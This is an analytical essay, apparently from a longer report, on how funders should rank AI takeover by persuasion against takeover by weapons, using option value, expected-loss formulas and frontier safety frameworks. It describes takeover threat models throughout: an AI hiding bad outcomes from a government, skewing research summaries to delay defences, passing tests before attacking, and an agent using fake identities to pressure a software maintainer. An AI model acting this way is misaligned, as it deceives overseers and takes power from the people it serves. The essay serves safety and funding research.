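The two rates also affect each other. A failed uprising might lead the AI to automate the army sooner, and any surveillance it introduces to protect itself makes the next uprising less likely. But signs that lock-in was close might push hesitant people to act. The formula leaves out these effects. It also treats the world as a single population, although one country might remove the AI while its neighbour was locked in, and it measures only the chance of correction, not of recovery.

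Nobody has measured either rate for an AI takeover. Historical estimates of how often human dictatorships fall would be a poor guide, because all those dictatorships needed people to run them.

An AI that took power by persuasion would at first depend on soldiers, technicians and officials who were willing to serve it, and it could lose power if they changed their minds. That would stop being true once machines could do their jobs, or once the AI could make sure that nobody ever became unwilling. After that, people would need luck to regain power, such as a serious fault in the AI or help from a foreign power that it didn't control. Correction might stay possible for generations, or only for as long as it takes to automate an army.

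## Option value and dealing with irreversible risks first

People might be able to correct a persuasion-led takeover for years afterwards, but human extinction is permanent. The argument from timing is that work on weapons should therefore come first and work on persuasion can wait. Environmental economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s, whether to do something irreversible now or wait to learn more. Their work supports part of the argument, but only under conditions that a persuasive AI could remove.

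### What waiting is worth

**Option value** is the value of keeping a choice open until people have better information. Two papers showed why planners tend to overlook it. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied activities with uncertain environmental costs in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Henry (1974) looked at a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Planners often replace an uncertain future benefit with its average. The average leaves out their chance to learn something and decide differently, so they approve irreversible projects too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

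Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. A government can develop a piece of land now or preserve it for the time being. Development is permanent, so a government that develops now has no decision left to make later. If it preserves the land, it finds out at the start of the next period what each use is worth, and then picks the better one. Write P for the later benefit of preserving the land, D for the later benefit of developing it, and E for an expected value. Then:

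quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The first term is the average result for a government that learns before it chooses, and the second is the result for one that chooses by averages alone. The difference is never negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns and choose by averages. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" because economists already used "option value" for a different idea, which depends on people's dislike of risk and can be negative. Many writers now leave out the "quasi".

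Fisher shows that the same mathematics applies to a firm that can build a factory today or wait to see whether the price of its product rises. The option to wait is valuable only if the firm learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis likewise treats the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

People seem to reason this way, at least in the laboratory. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested Henry's prediction that someone who expects more information will take a less irreversible position today, and their data strongly supported it. The original proofs covered all-or-nothing projects and benefits that rise in proportion to a project's size. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists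 had thought, but fails for people who are very reluctant to accept less now for more later.

### Ceding authority to an AI

Suppose an AI adviser offers to take over the running of a government's police and electricity grid. Ceding this authority is worth +100 if the AI is trustworthy, which has a probability of 60%, and −100 if it isn't. Refusing is worth 0. If the government waits, it will find out which kind of AI it has, but the delay costs 5. (These numbers, like all the others in this section, are illustrative.)

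| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Cede now, irreversibly | 60% × 100 − 40% × 100 = 20 |
| Wait, and cede only if the AI proves trustworthy | 60% × 100 − 5 = 55 |
| Cede now, with a 90% chance of undoing a bad result | 60% × 100 − 40% × 10% × 100 = 56 |
| The same, but the AI hides half of the bad results | 60% × 100 − 40% × 55% × 100 = 38 |

A government that looked only at averages would compare 20 with 0 and cede at once. The quasi-option value is 60 − 20 = 40, and the delay reduces that by 5, so the government would give up 35 units by not waiting.

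If the government can undo 90% of bad results and return to where it started, ceding now is slightly better than waiting. But this assumes that the government recognises bad results. If the AI persuades it that half of them are good, it never tries to undo those, and its chance of undoing a bad result falls from 90% to 45%. Waiting is then better by 17. The two options are equal when the government can undo 87.5% of bad results, so waiting becomes better if the AI hides even 3% of them.

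Waiting helps less if the AI can also influence what the government learns in the meantime. Suppose it hides half of the bad cases during the trial period too, and the government then cedes authority permanently. Waiting would be worth 60 − 20 − 5 = 35, which is less than the 38 from ceding now and undoing the mistakes the government notices.

The AI might instead use the delay to persuade the government to cede authority no matter what the delay reveals. Waiting would then be worth only 15, less than ceding irreversibly on the first day. This is consistent with the result that quasi-option value is never negative, because that result assumes that whoever makes the later choice has the same goals as whoever decided to wait.

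### What irreversibility does and doesn't imply

An irreversible action can be worth taking even when quasi-option value is positive, though quasi-option value is sometimes mistaken for a general rule against such actions. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected this mistake in *Quasi-Option Value*, a reply to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had confused quasi-option value with the overall advantage of preserving the land. That overall advantage can be negative. If delay cost the government 50 instead of 5, the quasi-option value would still be 40, but ceding now would be worth 20 and waiting only 10. Arrow and Fisher had said in 1974 that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, because irreversibility just reduces its benefits, which one then weighs against its costs as usual.

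Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value isn't a separate benefit to add to the others. An analysis that allows for learning already includes it, and only an analysis based on averages needs the correction. Similarly, a funder ranking takeovers might lower its estimate of the expected loss from persuasion because people could recover from it, and then also put weapons first because nobody could recover from them, which counts the same difference twice. The argument from timing adds something only if the order of the work changes what people can learn or still do.

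How people learn also matters. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where people can get information without going ahead with the project, from dependent learning, where they can get it only by going ahead. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. But an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, and that need strengthens the case for some development now.

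Testing an AI before giving it authority is independent learning. Letting it run one small town's police is dependent learning, which makes sense only if a small trial reveals how the AI would behave with more power. Freeman's model assumed that any development would reveal everything, which would favour the smallest possible trial. But a misaligned AI might behave well in the town in order to gain control of the country, as in Bostrom's scenario of an AI that passes every test before it attacks. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines the extreme case, in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information. If AI were like that, the government would learn nothing by waiting and would have to decide whether the risk was worth taking at all.

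### Irreversible precautions

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) turns option value into a principle for regulators. He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should spend something now to keep the option of preventing it later. He adds a second principle for catastrophes, which recommends special precautions against the worst cases. The second principle gives no reason to prioritise either persuasion or weapons, because a takeover by either could be catastrophic. The first supports prioritising weapons only if a takeover by persuasion is more reversible.

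Sunstein also recognised that irreversibility is an ambiguous guide, because precautions commit resources irreversibly too. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. A government that spends its budget on pathogen detectors can't turn them into a service that checks what AI advisers tell ministers. And if it refuses to give a trustworthy AI any authority over hospitals, patients whom the AI would have saved may die. Because both sides involve irreversible losses, the rule "irreversible risks first" can't settle the matter without estimates of each loss's size and likelihood.

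Harms can also be reversible in different ways. The post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes effects that fade once we stop causing them from effects we could reverse by trying. After a takeover the AI would still be talking to people, so the government would have to actively reverse the effects rather than wait for them to fade, and somebody would have to want to do that.

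### Which threat to defend against first

Suppose a persuasion-led takeover and a weapons-led one each have a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100. A government can defend against only one of them now, and the defence works perfectly. Nobody can undo the loss from weapons, so the expected loss from leaving that threat undefended is 10% × 100 = 10.

If persuasion succeeds, people always try to remove the AI. The attempt costs 10 whether or not it works, and it works 80% of the time. Leaving persuasion undefended therefore costs:

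10% × (20% × 100 + 10) = 3

Defending against weapons saves more than three times as much, and persuasion can wait. But now suppose that three times in four nobody attempts correction, because people either don't know that anything is wrong or don't mind. The cost of leaving persuasion undefended becomes:

10% × (75% × 100 + 25% × 30) = 8.25

(The 30 is the average loss when people do try, as in the first calculation.) Weapons still come first, but by a much smaller margin. If the probability of a weapons-led takeover stayed at 10%, a persuasion-led one would have to be more than 33% likely to take priority in the first case, but only more than about 12% likely in the second. Nobody can estimate either probability precisely enough to tell 10% from 12%.

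The gap between 3 and 8.25 is also the value of keeping people able and willing to attempt correction. A government that defended against weapons could therefore spend up to 5.25 on ensuring that people would always try, and still come out ahead. It might pay for independent news organisations, or keep some officials away from AI advisers altogether. This would be buying Sunstein's option in the case of persuasion, and a government doesn't get that option simply by leaving persuasion for later.

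### Which opportunity disappears first

The argument from timing depends on which harm is irreversible. It should also depend on which chance to prevent harm will disappear first, since delay can mean missing an important window, as the post on preserving option value points out.

Suppose that each 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, and that each defence takes two years to build. The government has no defence against either threat for the first two years, so the order only affects which threat it is still exposed to in years three and four. If it defends against weapons first, the extra exposure to persuasion adds an expected loss of 2% × 82.5, or 1.65. If it defends against persuasion first, the extra exposure to weapons adds an expected loss of 2% × 100, or 2. The government should therefore defend against weapons first, but the wrong order would increase its expected loss by only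 0.35.

Starting with weapons could lose far more if the defence against persuasion can't wait. Rules about how ministers use AI advisers may be easy to pass while few ministers have them, but nearly impossible once all ministers depend on them. If the defence against persuasion can only be started now, starting with weapons leaves persuasion undefended for the remaining eight years, a loss of 8% × 82.5 = 6.6. Starting with persuasion still loses only 2. Even if people would always try to correct a persuasion-led takeover, eight years of exposure would lose 8% × 30 = 2.4, so persuasion should still come first.

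The opportunity to prevent a takeover by weapons could also close first. A government may have only a short time to regulate the sale of synthetic DNA before the equipment to make it becomes cheap and common, which would be a reason to address weapons first. Whether a takeover can be reversed doesn't determine how long there is to prevent it.

### What a later correction needs

A plan to deal with persuasion after it succeeds relies on a future decision-maker, perhaps an electorate or a group of generals, having honest information, intact values, and the power to act. In the timing example, the 25% chance of an attempt could come from a 50% chance that people learn the truth and a 50% chance that those who learn it still object. The 80% chance that an attempt works reflects their power to act. The overall chance of correction is 50% × 50% × 80%, or 20%.

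Persuasion by an AI directly distorts people's information and values, and takes away their power only later, as they hand systems over to it. Cyber attacks and weapons mainly take away power, and usually leave behind people who know something is wrong and want to fix it.

Postponing prevention also requires honest information and intact values, even before any takeover. A funder who plans to start work on persuasion in ten years needs to notice if the danger arrives in five. By then, the funder's research summaries may come from AI systems, including the kind the work would be about. An AI could delay the work indefinitely by making each year's evidence look slightly less worrying than it was. Biosecurity funders don't face this problem from pathogens themselves, but they might face it from an AI that planned to use pathogens.

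A defender of the argument from timing can reply that persuaded people, or their children, may still change their minds, whereas weapons may kill everyone. *Option value, an introductory guide* notes that people in the effective altruism movement have used option value to argue for reducing existential risk. The argument is clearest for extinction, which ends every option at once. If weapons would certainly kill everyone, even a 20% chance of correcting persuasion is a good reason to defend against weapons first, other things being equal. That reason is weaker if a world where persuasion is never corrected might be worse than extinction.

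The reply is right about extinction, but it doesn't cover every weapons-led takeover. Rodriguez thought extinction very unlikely even after a collapse that killed 90% of people. Suppose a weapons attack leaves survivors who always try to recover, and each attempt carries the same loss of 10. If they succeed more than 27.5% of the time, the expected loss from weapons falls below 8.25, and defending against persuasion should come first. This calculation leaves out the deaths from the attack itself, and including them would raise the break-even point, perhaps by a lot. It also assumes that the AI is gone or that the survivors can defeat it.

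## From recovery probability to priority

A funder who thinks people are more likely to recover from a persuasion-led takeover still has to decide how much lower to rank it. That depends on how likely each kind of takeover is, how much harm would remain after a recovery, and how much of the risk another year's work would remove. For each route:

expected loss = p[(1 − r)V + rD]

- p is the probability that a takeover by this route succeeds
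- r is the recovery probability
- V is the loss if humanity never recovers (written V − U in the earlier formula)
- D is the loss that remains even if humanity does recover, such as deaths or lost centuries

The value of r depends on whether correction comes before lock-in, and on how much correction restores. To turn expected loss into priority, multiply it by s, the share of the risk that one more unit of effort would remove:

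priority = s × p[(1 − r)V + rD]

If p is 10%, r is 0.5, V is 100 and D is 0, the expected loss is 5. A grant that removed 2% of the risk would then save 0.1. (These numbers and the others in this section are illustrative, except where a source gives them.)

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) breaks value down in a similar way. Something's significance is the average value it contributes per unit of time, and its persistence is how long it lasts. One version of the framework multiplies these by the probability that the thing comes about. For an AI regime, significance is the loss per year, and a recovery reduces the total loss by shortening the regime's persistence. If a regime falls after 300 years of a million-year future and its fall restores everything, D is tiny compared with V, so setting D to zero is a reasonable starting point.

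### How large the discount is

Compare persuasion with weapons, with D at zero and everything except r the same for both. Then p, V and s cancel out, and only the chances of not recovering matter. If r is 0.5 for persuasion and 0.05 for weapons, persuasion's priority relative to weapons is:

0.5 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.53

Work on persuasion-led takeover then has a little over half the priority of work on weapons-led takeover for the next grant. If a persuasion-led takeover were also twice as likely as a weapons-led one, the two would again have about equal priority.

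This table keeps r at 0.05 for weapons and varies it for persuasion:

| r for persuasion | Persuasion's priority relative to weapons | How many times likelier persuasion must be to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| 0.905 | 0.10 | 10 |

A tenfold discount requires r to be about 0.905, so humanity would have to recover from about nine in ten successful takeovers. Someone who says only that persuasion is easier to reverse could mean any discount from 16% to 89%.

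Large discounts also require a lot of confidence. Suppose a funder is 80% sure that r is 0.95 for persuasion, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it is 0.2, because people might not want to go back. The average is 0.8, which gives a ratio of 0.21. That is four times the 0.05 the funder would get by ignoring the pessimistic possibility.

The discount shrinks further if recovery is incomplete. If D is 10% of V for both routes, the ratio at r = 0.5 rises only from 0.53 to 0.58, but at r = 0.9 it nearly doubles, from 0.11 to 0.20. Even if recovery were certain, the ratio would be slightly above 0.1, so no recovery probability could justify a tenfold discount.

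A D of 10% is plausible, since people might remove the AI and still end up with permanently, if only somewhat, worse institutions or values. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) approximates the expected value of the future as Surviving × Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. Because the two are multiplied, cutting Flourishing by 10% lowers expected value as much as cutting Surviving by 10%. A funder who considered only whether humanity escaped the regime would miss the loss of Flourishing.

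A subtler mistake is to estimate p and r separately and multiply the averages. MacAskill and colleagues warn that the expectation of a product isn't usually the product of the expectations. Here the two are probably linked, because an AI that is better at persuasion is both more likely to take over and harder to remove afterwards.

Suppose AI persuasion is equally likely to turn out weak or strong. If it is weak, p is 2% and r is 0.8. If it is strong, p is 18% and r is 0.2. When V is 100, the expected loss is 0.4 in the weak case and 14.4 in the strong one, an average of 7.4. Using the average p of 10% and the average r of 0.5 would give an expected loss of only 5. The difference arises because most successful takeovers happen in the strong case, so the recovery probability given a takeover is only 0.26. With weapons still at 10% and 0.05, persuasion's relative priority is therefore 0.78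 instead of 0.53.

### What estimates exist

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of p or r for persuasion-led takeover. Even estimates for AI catastrophe in general, which people in the field often state as "p(doom)", are guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

Some surveys divide the risk by scenario, but not by route. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers how likely various scenarios were, given that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of five scenarios, and 20% for "other". The five included war and misuse, but not takeover by persuasion. The researchers' median confidence in their estimates was 2 out of 7.

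The nearest thing to published values of p and r comes from Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report that builds on that survey. It gives each scenario a score out of 10 for plausibility and another for severity, meaning the chance of an existential catastrophe if the scenario happens. Severity is therefore a rough counterpart to 1 − r. Persuasion plays a part in several of the scenarios, including these three:

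| Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent Strings | A coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology worldwide through AI propaganda, trade and surveillance | 3 | 5 |
| Hell on Earth | Groups use AI propaganda to spread ideologies that glorify suffering | 2 | 8 |
| 21st Century Visigoths | Terrorists get AI-designed weapons and use persuasion tools to recruit experts | 5 | 8 |

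Martin rates Hell on Earth below scenarios that end in extinction because it might not be permanent, which is something like a reversibility discount. Even so, Hell on Earth scores 8 for severity, the same as the scenario with weapons, and ranks below that scenario only because Martin finds it less plausible. Silent Strings scores lower than the Visigoths on both severity and plausibility, partly because Martin expects some dissent and diversity to survive.

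These scores can't simply go into the formula. Martin describes them as initial intuitions meant to show which scenarios deserve more research, and a plausibility of 4 needn't mean twice the probability of a 2. They also concern people who misuse AI, not a misaligned AI. One reason Martin doesn't rate the Visigoths higher is that few human attackers would want to kill everyone, but a misaligned AI might have no such reluctance. If so, a weapons-led takeover would be more severe, which would support the argument for ranking persuasion lower.

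Martin rates Silent Strings and Hell on Earth lower partly because highly effective persuasion technology "remains speculative". That judgement looks weaker now that AI has changed people's minds more than champion debaters could, though changing opinions on a policy question falls far short of converting the world to an ideology.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Premise 4 assumes that the routes are alike in probability and in the cost of reducing them. A framework that charities and funders often use to compare global problems can test this. Holden Karnofsky proposed it, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out a quantitative version. It multiplies three factors:

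- importance, or scale: how much good it would do to solve the problem
- tractability, or solvability: what fraction of the problem we would expect to solve by doubling the effort on it
- neglectedness: how little effort already goes into it

Importance corresponds to p[(1 − r)V + rD], while tractability and neglectedness together determine s. The recovery probability r therefore affects only importance, and the other two factors could easily outweigh its effect.

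80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much. On that scale, a ratio of 0.53 is a difference of just over half a point. The rows of the scoring table are two points apart, so someone using it would probably put persuasion and weapons in the same row for importance. By comparison, a problem with 100 people working on it would score two points higher for neglectedness than one with 1,000.

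Neglected problems are attractive because returns usually diminish, as the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort solves about the same amount of the problem. In that case:

s = a ÷ W

Here W is the amount of work already under way and a measures how tractable the problem is. If a were the same for both routes but half as many people worked on persuasion, s would be twice as high for persuasion, which would cancel a discount of 0.53.

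The same formula shows how to divide a budget. The next dollar is equally well spent on persuasion or weapons when W for persuasion is 0.53 times W for weapons. So if weapons work receives $100 million, additional money should go to persuasion until it receives about $53 million. A discount of this size is a reason to give persuasion about a third of the combined budget rather than postpone it until the weapons work is finished.

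*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the 80,000 Hours framework, finds very little justification for the emphasis that effective altruists place on neglectedness. MacAskill and colleagues explain that its importance depends on how returns change as more people work on a problem. If returns are linear, the thousandth worker achieves as much as the first, so the size of the workforce doesn't affect how much an extra worker would achieve. Returns might even increase at first. For example, a service that checks what AI advisers tell ministers might achieve little until it covers most of the cabinet. In that case, neglect would not make work on persuasion a higher priority, and a small grant might do no good.

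80,000 Hours considers a problem's neglect a good sign only if others have bad reasons for neglecting it. If funders avoid work on persuasion-led takeover because they think people could easily reverse it, their neglect is a mistake only to the extent that premise 1 (that power won by persuasion is more likely to be undone) is wrong. If premise 1 is right, r already includes the discount for it, and the low W is still an opportunity as long as returns diminish.

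Counting the people who work on a problem is also difficult. Banks pay to keep hackers out and hospitals pay to control infections for reasons unrelated to AI takeover, and journalists and teachers help people resist manipulation. 80,000 Hours usually excludes this indirect effort from its neglectedness scores and accounts for it under solvability, because others may already have tried many of the promising approaches. If weapons and cyber attack receive more useful indirect effort than persuasion, the next grant for either may achieve less than we would expect from counting specialists.

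Tractability is the hardest factor to judge. People can test defences against persuasion, such as limits on how much an AI can write, in ordinary experiments. But governments may hesitate to restrict the advice that officials can hear. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a more definite task than defending against persuasion. 80,000 Hours points out that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so it is fairer to compare DNA screening with an equally specific task, such as keeping AI advisers out of decisions about military command, than with persuasion as a whole.

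The assumption of equal probability is also doubtful, because a misaligned AI might choose its route partly by how likely people are to reverse the result. If it expected persuaded people to change their minds, it would have a reason to prefer hacking or weapons. That would lower p for persuasion and strengthen the case for giving it less priority.

But attempts at persuasion may be easier to repeat. A failed attack with a pathogen would probably alert the world, while a minister who ignores one piece of bad advice may not suspect anything. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be nearly 10%.

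Defences could also change the probabilities. A government that made weapons very hard to obtain might push an AI towards persuasion. A ranking based on today's probabilities could then go out of date because people had acted on it.

Premise 4 is therefore a simplifying assumption with little evidence behind it. It isn't clear whether the differences would raise the priority of persuasion or of weapons, so dropping the premise doesn't show that persuasion should rank higher. But a twofold difference in probability, tractability or neglectedness could cancel the discount from r = 0.5, and nobody knows these quantities to within a factor of two.

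### If only people now alive count

Most of this analysis assumes that the long-term future matters a great deal. Someone who disagrees can still use the framework, because 80,000 Hours allows other definitions of scale. If only people alive today count, weapons rank far above persuasion because weapons kill people.

On this view, a recovery in later centuries does nothing for the victims of the attack. Losses here are measured as a percentage of all the wellbeing that people now alive have ahead of them. If a weapons attack kills 90% of these people, V and D are both at least 90, because the dead lose everything whether or not the survivors rebuild. The recovery probability for weapons therefore drops out of the calculation.

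A persuasion-led takeover might make life under the AI worse without killing many people. If V is 30, D is 5 and r is 0.5, the average loss is:

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 5 = 17.5

If the two routes are equally probable and equally hard to reduce, persuasion's priority relative to weapons is then 17.5 ÷ 90, or 0.19. The ratio would still be only 0.33 if nobody ever recovered from a persuasion-led takeover, so most of the discount comes from the difference between living under an AI and being dead. Someone who thinks living under an AI is much less bad than being dead has a good reason to rank persuasion lower, but that reason doesn't depend much on reversibility.

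Recovery would also have to come soon enough to help the people alive at the takeover. If the AI's regime fell after 300 years, they would all be dead, barring great advances in medicine. So r should be the chance of recovery within their lifetimes, which may be much lower than the chance of recovery at any time. If r were 0.2, the average loss would rise to 25 and the ratio to 0.28.

The result also depends on what makes life go well. People who were content under the AI might lose little wellbeing, so V could be close to zero. Someone who thinks losing control of their lives is bad for people even when they don't mind would set V higher. And if the AI treated people cruelly enough, V could exceed 90.

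Cyber attack could rank close to either route, depending on whether supplies of food and water continued.

### Persuasion as a step towards other takeovers

So far, this section has treated the expected loss from each route separately. But persuasion can help an AI take over by other means, so work on persuasion can also reduce the risk from weapons and cyber attacks. *Risks from AI persuasion* leaves open whether persuasion is best seen as a separate threat, an example of how alignment can go wrong, or a factor in how the world changes over the next decade or two. If it is mainly such a factor, ranking persuasion-led takeover separately will understate the value of work on persuasion.

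To get armed drones, for example, an AI might have to persuade a general to hand them over. In the Visigoths scenario, persuasion tools help terrorists recruit skilled people and keep them committed to mass killing, a task Martin considers one of the biggest obstacles such groups face. Forethought lists persuasion, weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence among the abilities a small group could combine to seize power. *Incident Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, describes a real mixed case from that July. An AI agent in a cyber test used fake identities to try to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

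The value of blocking this shared step can be calculated. Suppose a weapons-led takeover has a 4% probability, and in half of those cases the AI needs allies whom it has persuaded. Halving its success at persuasion then removes:

4% × 50% × 50% = 1 percentage point

The probability of a weapons-led takeover falls from 4% to 3%, even though nobody has worked on weapons. The avoided cases are weapons-led takeovers, so the recovery probability for weapons applies to them, which is r = 0.05. With V at 100, preventing them saves 1% × 100 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.95.

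Now let a persuasion-led takeover also have a 4% probability, with r at 0.5. Two programmes that cost the same, one on persuasion and one on weapons, each halve the AI's success in their own area:

| | Saved on persuasion-led takeover | Saved on weapons-led takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion programme | 2% × 50 = 1.00 | 1% × 95 = 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Weapons programme | 0 | 2% × 95 = 1.90 | 1.90 |

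The persuasion programme is worth 0.53 times as much as the weapons programme if only persuasion-led takeovers are counted. It is worth slightly more once the shared step is included. The recovery probabilities and the probability of each takeover do not change.

The result depends on what a blocked AI does next. Instead of persuading people, it might pay or blackmail them, or hack the drones that a general refused to hand over. If it found another way in half of the blocked cases, the persuasion programme would save about 0.48 on weapons-led takeover and 1.48 in total, so weapons would come first again.

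Work to keep weapons from AIs could also have spillovers. An AI that rose to power by persuasion might need armed drones to survive the first revolt, and a programme that kept it from getting them would then reduce persuasion-led takeovers. A full comparison would have to include spillovers in both directions, along with the effects on cyber attack.

Persuasion may also become less important as a shared step. Once robots could replace soldiers, staff laboratories and guard data centres, an AI might no longer need to persuade anyone. Until then, people have to approve the robots, pay for them and decide whose orders they follow, so persuasion may matter most in the years before AI can do without people.

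Martin's recommendations reflect this difference between a scenario and a capability. The report calls war the biggest threat overall and gives Silent Strings and Hell on Earth low plausibility. But it puts automated persuasion first on its list of capabilities AI laboratories should avoid, because it can get people to act against their own interests without payment or force. Automated persuasion appears in several of the report's scenarios, so avoiding it could help with each of those.

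The comparison above also raises a difficulty for premise 3. The two takeovers are equally probable, and each programme halves the probability of one of them at the same cost. A persuasion-led takeover destroys less expected value, so by premise 3 it should have lower priority, but the persuasion programme is worth slightly more.

Someone can rescue premise 3 by counting everything that a programme changes, since 80,000 Hours recommends that scale ideally include benefits for other problems. But the funder is then ranking programmes, and the expected loss from each route is only one input to that ranking.

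Some programmes reduce the risk from several routes at once. Forethought thinks countermeasures could reduce the risk of AI-enabled coups to "very low levels" if work starts promptly. Many of those it proposes, such as auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and sharing access to them among several independent groups, would make a coup harder whether its leaders relied on weapons, hacking or propaganda. Work that made an AI less likely to seek power would also lower p for persuasion, cyber attack and weapons. A funder could support either kind of work without deciding how much easier it is to recover from one kind of takeover than another.

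## How AI developers and the EU have used reversibility to rank persuasion

Some AI companies have also used reversibility to decide which risks to prioritize. OpenAI began tracking persuasion as a potential catastrophic risk in December 2023. It stopped in April 2025, when it also adopted a test based partly on whether people can undo a harm. Google DeepMind and the EU, however, have since listed manipulation by AI among the most serious risks.

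Companies set out these choices in frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic and OpenAI published early examples in 2023, and more than a dozen companies have followed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Because a framework can oblige a developer to delay a release or stop training, it covers only a few risks.

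The Frontier Model Forum describes four features that make a risk suitable for this treatment: AI adds to the risk beyond what existing tools allow, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and its effects could be instantaneous or irreversible. The last feature matters because developers may get too little warning to react once the harm begins. In June 2025, the Forum saw a consensus forming around three areas, which did not include persuasion: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber attacks; and AI systems that act autonomously against human intentions or improve themselves rapidly.

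### Persuasion as a tracked risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It had four levels of persuasive ability:

| Level | What the model's content can do | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Match typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
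| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | Could be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets |

Under these rules, OpenAI could release a model only if its safeguards brought the risk down to Medium or below, and could develop it further only if the risk was High or below. If no safeguard could bring a model's persuasion risk below Critical, OpenAI would therefore have had to stop developing it.

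By these definitions, current AI is probably past Medium, since it changed more minds in the 2026 experiments than champion debaters did. It is harder to say whether it has reached High, because experiments can't easily measure whether an AI is a "country-wide change agent". Critical is much further off, because it requires getting almost anyone to act against their own interests, which is far harder than getting people to give 21 pence more to charity.

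The company called its original categories the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Its persuasion category included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information).

### Five criteria and an incomplete explanation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) replaced these categories with biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. The last column of this table is a rough assessment, not OpenAI's own, of how a persuasion-led takeover would fare against them.

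| Criterion | What it requires | Persuasion-led takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Researchers have described such paths, but nobody has seen one completed |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Existing tests measure changes in opinion and small acts, not the ability to take power |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Might cause neither |
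| Net new | An outcome people couldn't achieve at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Propaganda is old, but no propagandist could privately advise every minister at once |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Probably gradual, and a remedy may exist in theory |

OpenAI explained in one sentence why it removed persuasion, writing that the framework covers risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms" and that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criterion they fail. The mention of severe harms suggests the third criterion, but "criteria" could refer to any of them.

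If severity was the reason, the definition matters a great deal, because it counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage but not loss of political control. If an AI ran a country through ministers who trusted it, while the economy grew and nobody died, the definition would not class this as severe harm, even if the country never governed itself again. The takeover would count only if it led to a harm the definition includes, such as deaths from famine or an economic collapse.

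However, severity alone can't easily explain the change. OpenAI tracked persuasion under its 2023 definition of catastrophic risk, which also referred to economic damage and to the severe harm or death of many people. The 2023 definition explicitly included existential risk, which the 2025 one doesn't, and it used "many" where the 2025 one uses the more specific "thousands". But neither definition counts political control as such.

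OpenAI also argued that many of the challenges around persuasion need solutions at a "systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work with C2PA, a group that develops standards for recording where digital content comes from, and to its support for state laws on the same subject. These measures could help people recognise a fabricated video, but they would do little to stop an adviser from misleading a minister by selecting true facts.

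### Where persuasion went

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would address persuasion outside the framework, through the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, through restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations of misuse, including influence operations. The company said it would also continue to study how persuasive its models are.

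Restrictions on customers and investigations of misuse are mainly meant to stop people from using AI to manipulate others. In a persuasion-led takeover, the AI itself is the manipulator, so OpenAI's Model Spec is the more relevant safeguard. OpenAI revised it in October 2026 around five values. One is human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. But OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. The Model Spec is also a weak defence against a misaligned AI, because it only describes good behaviour.

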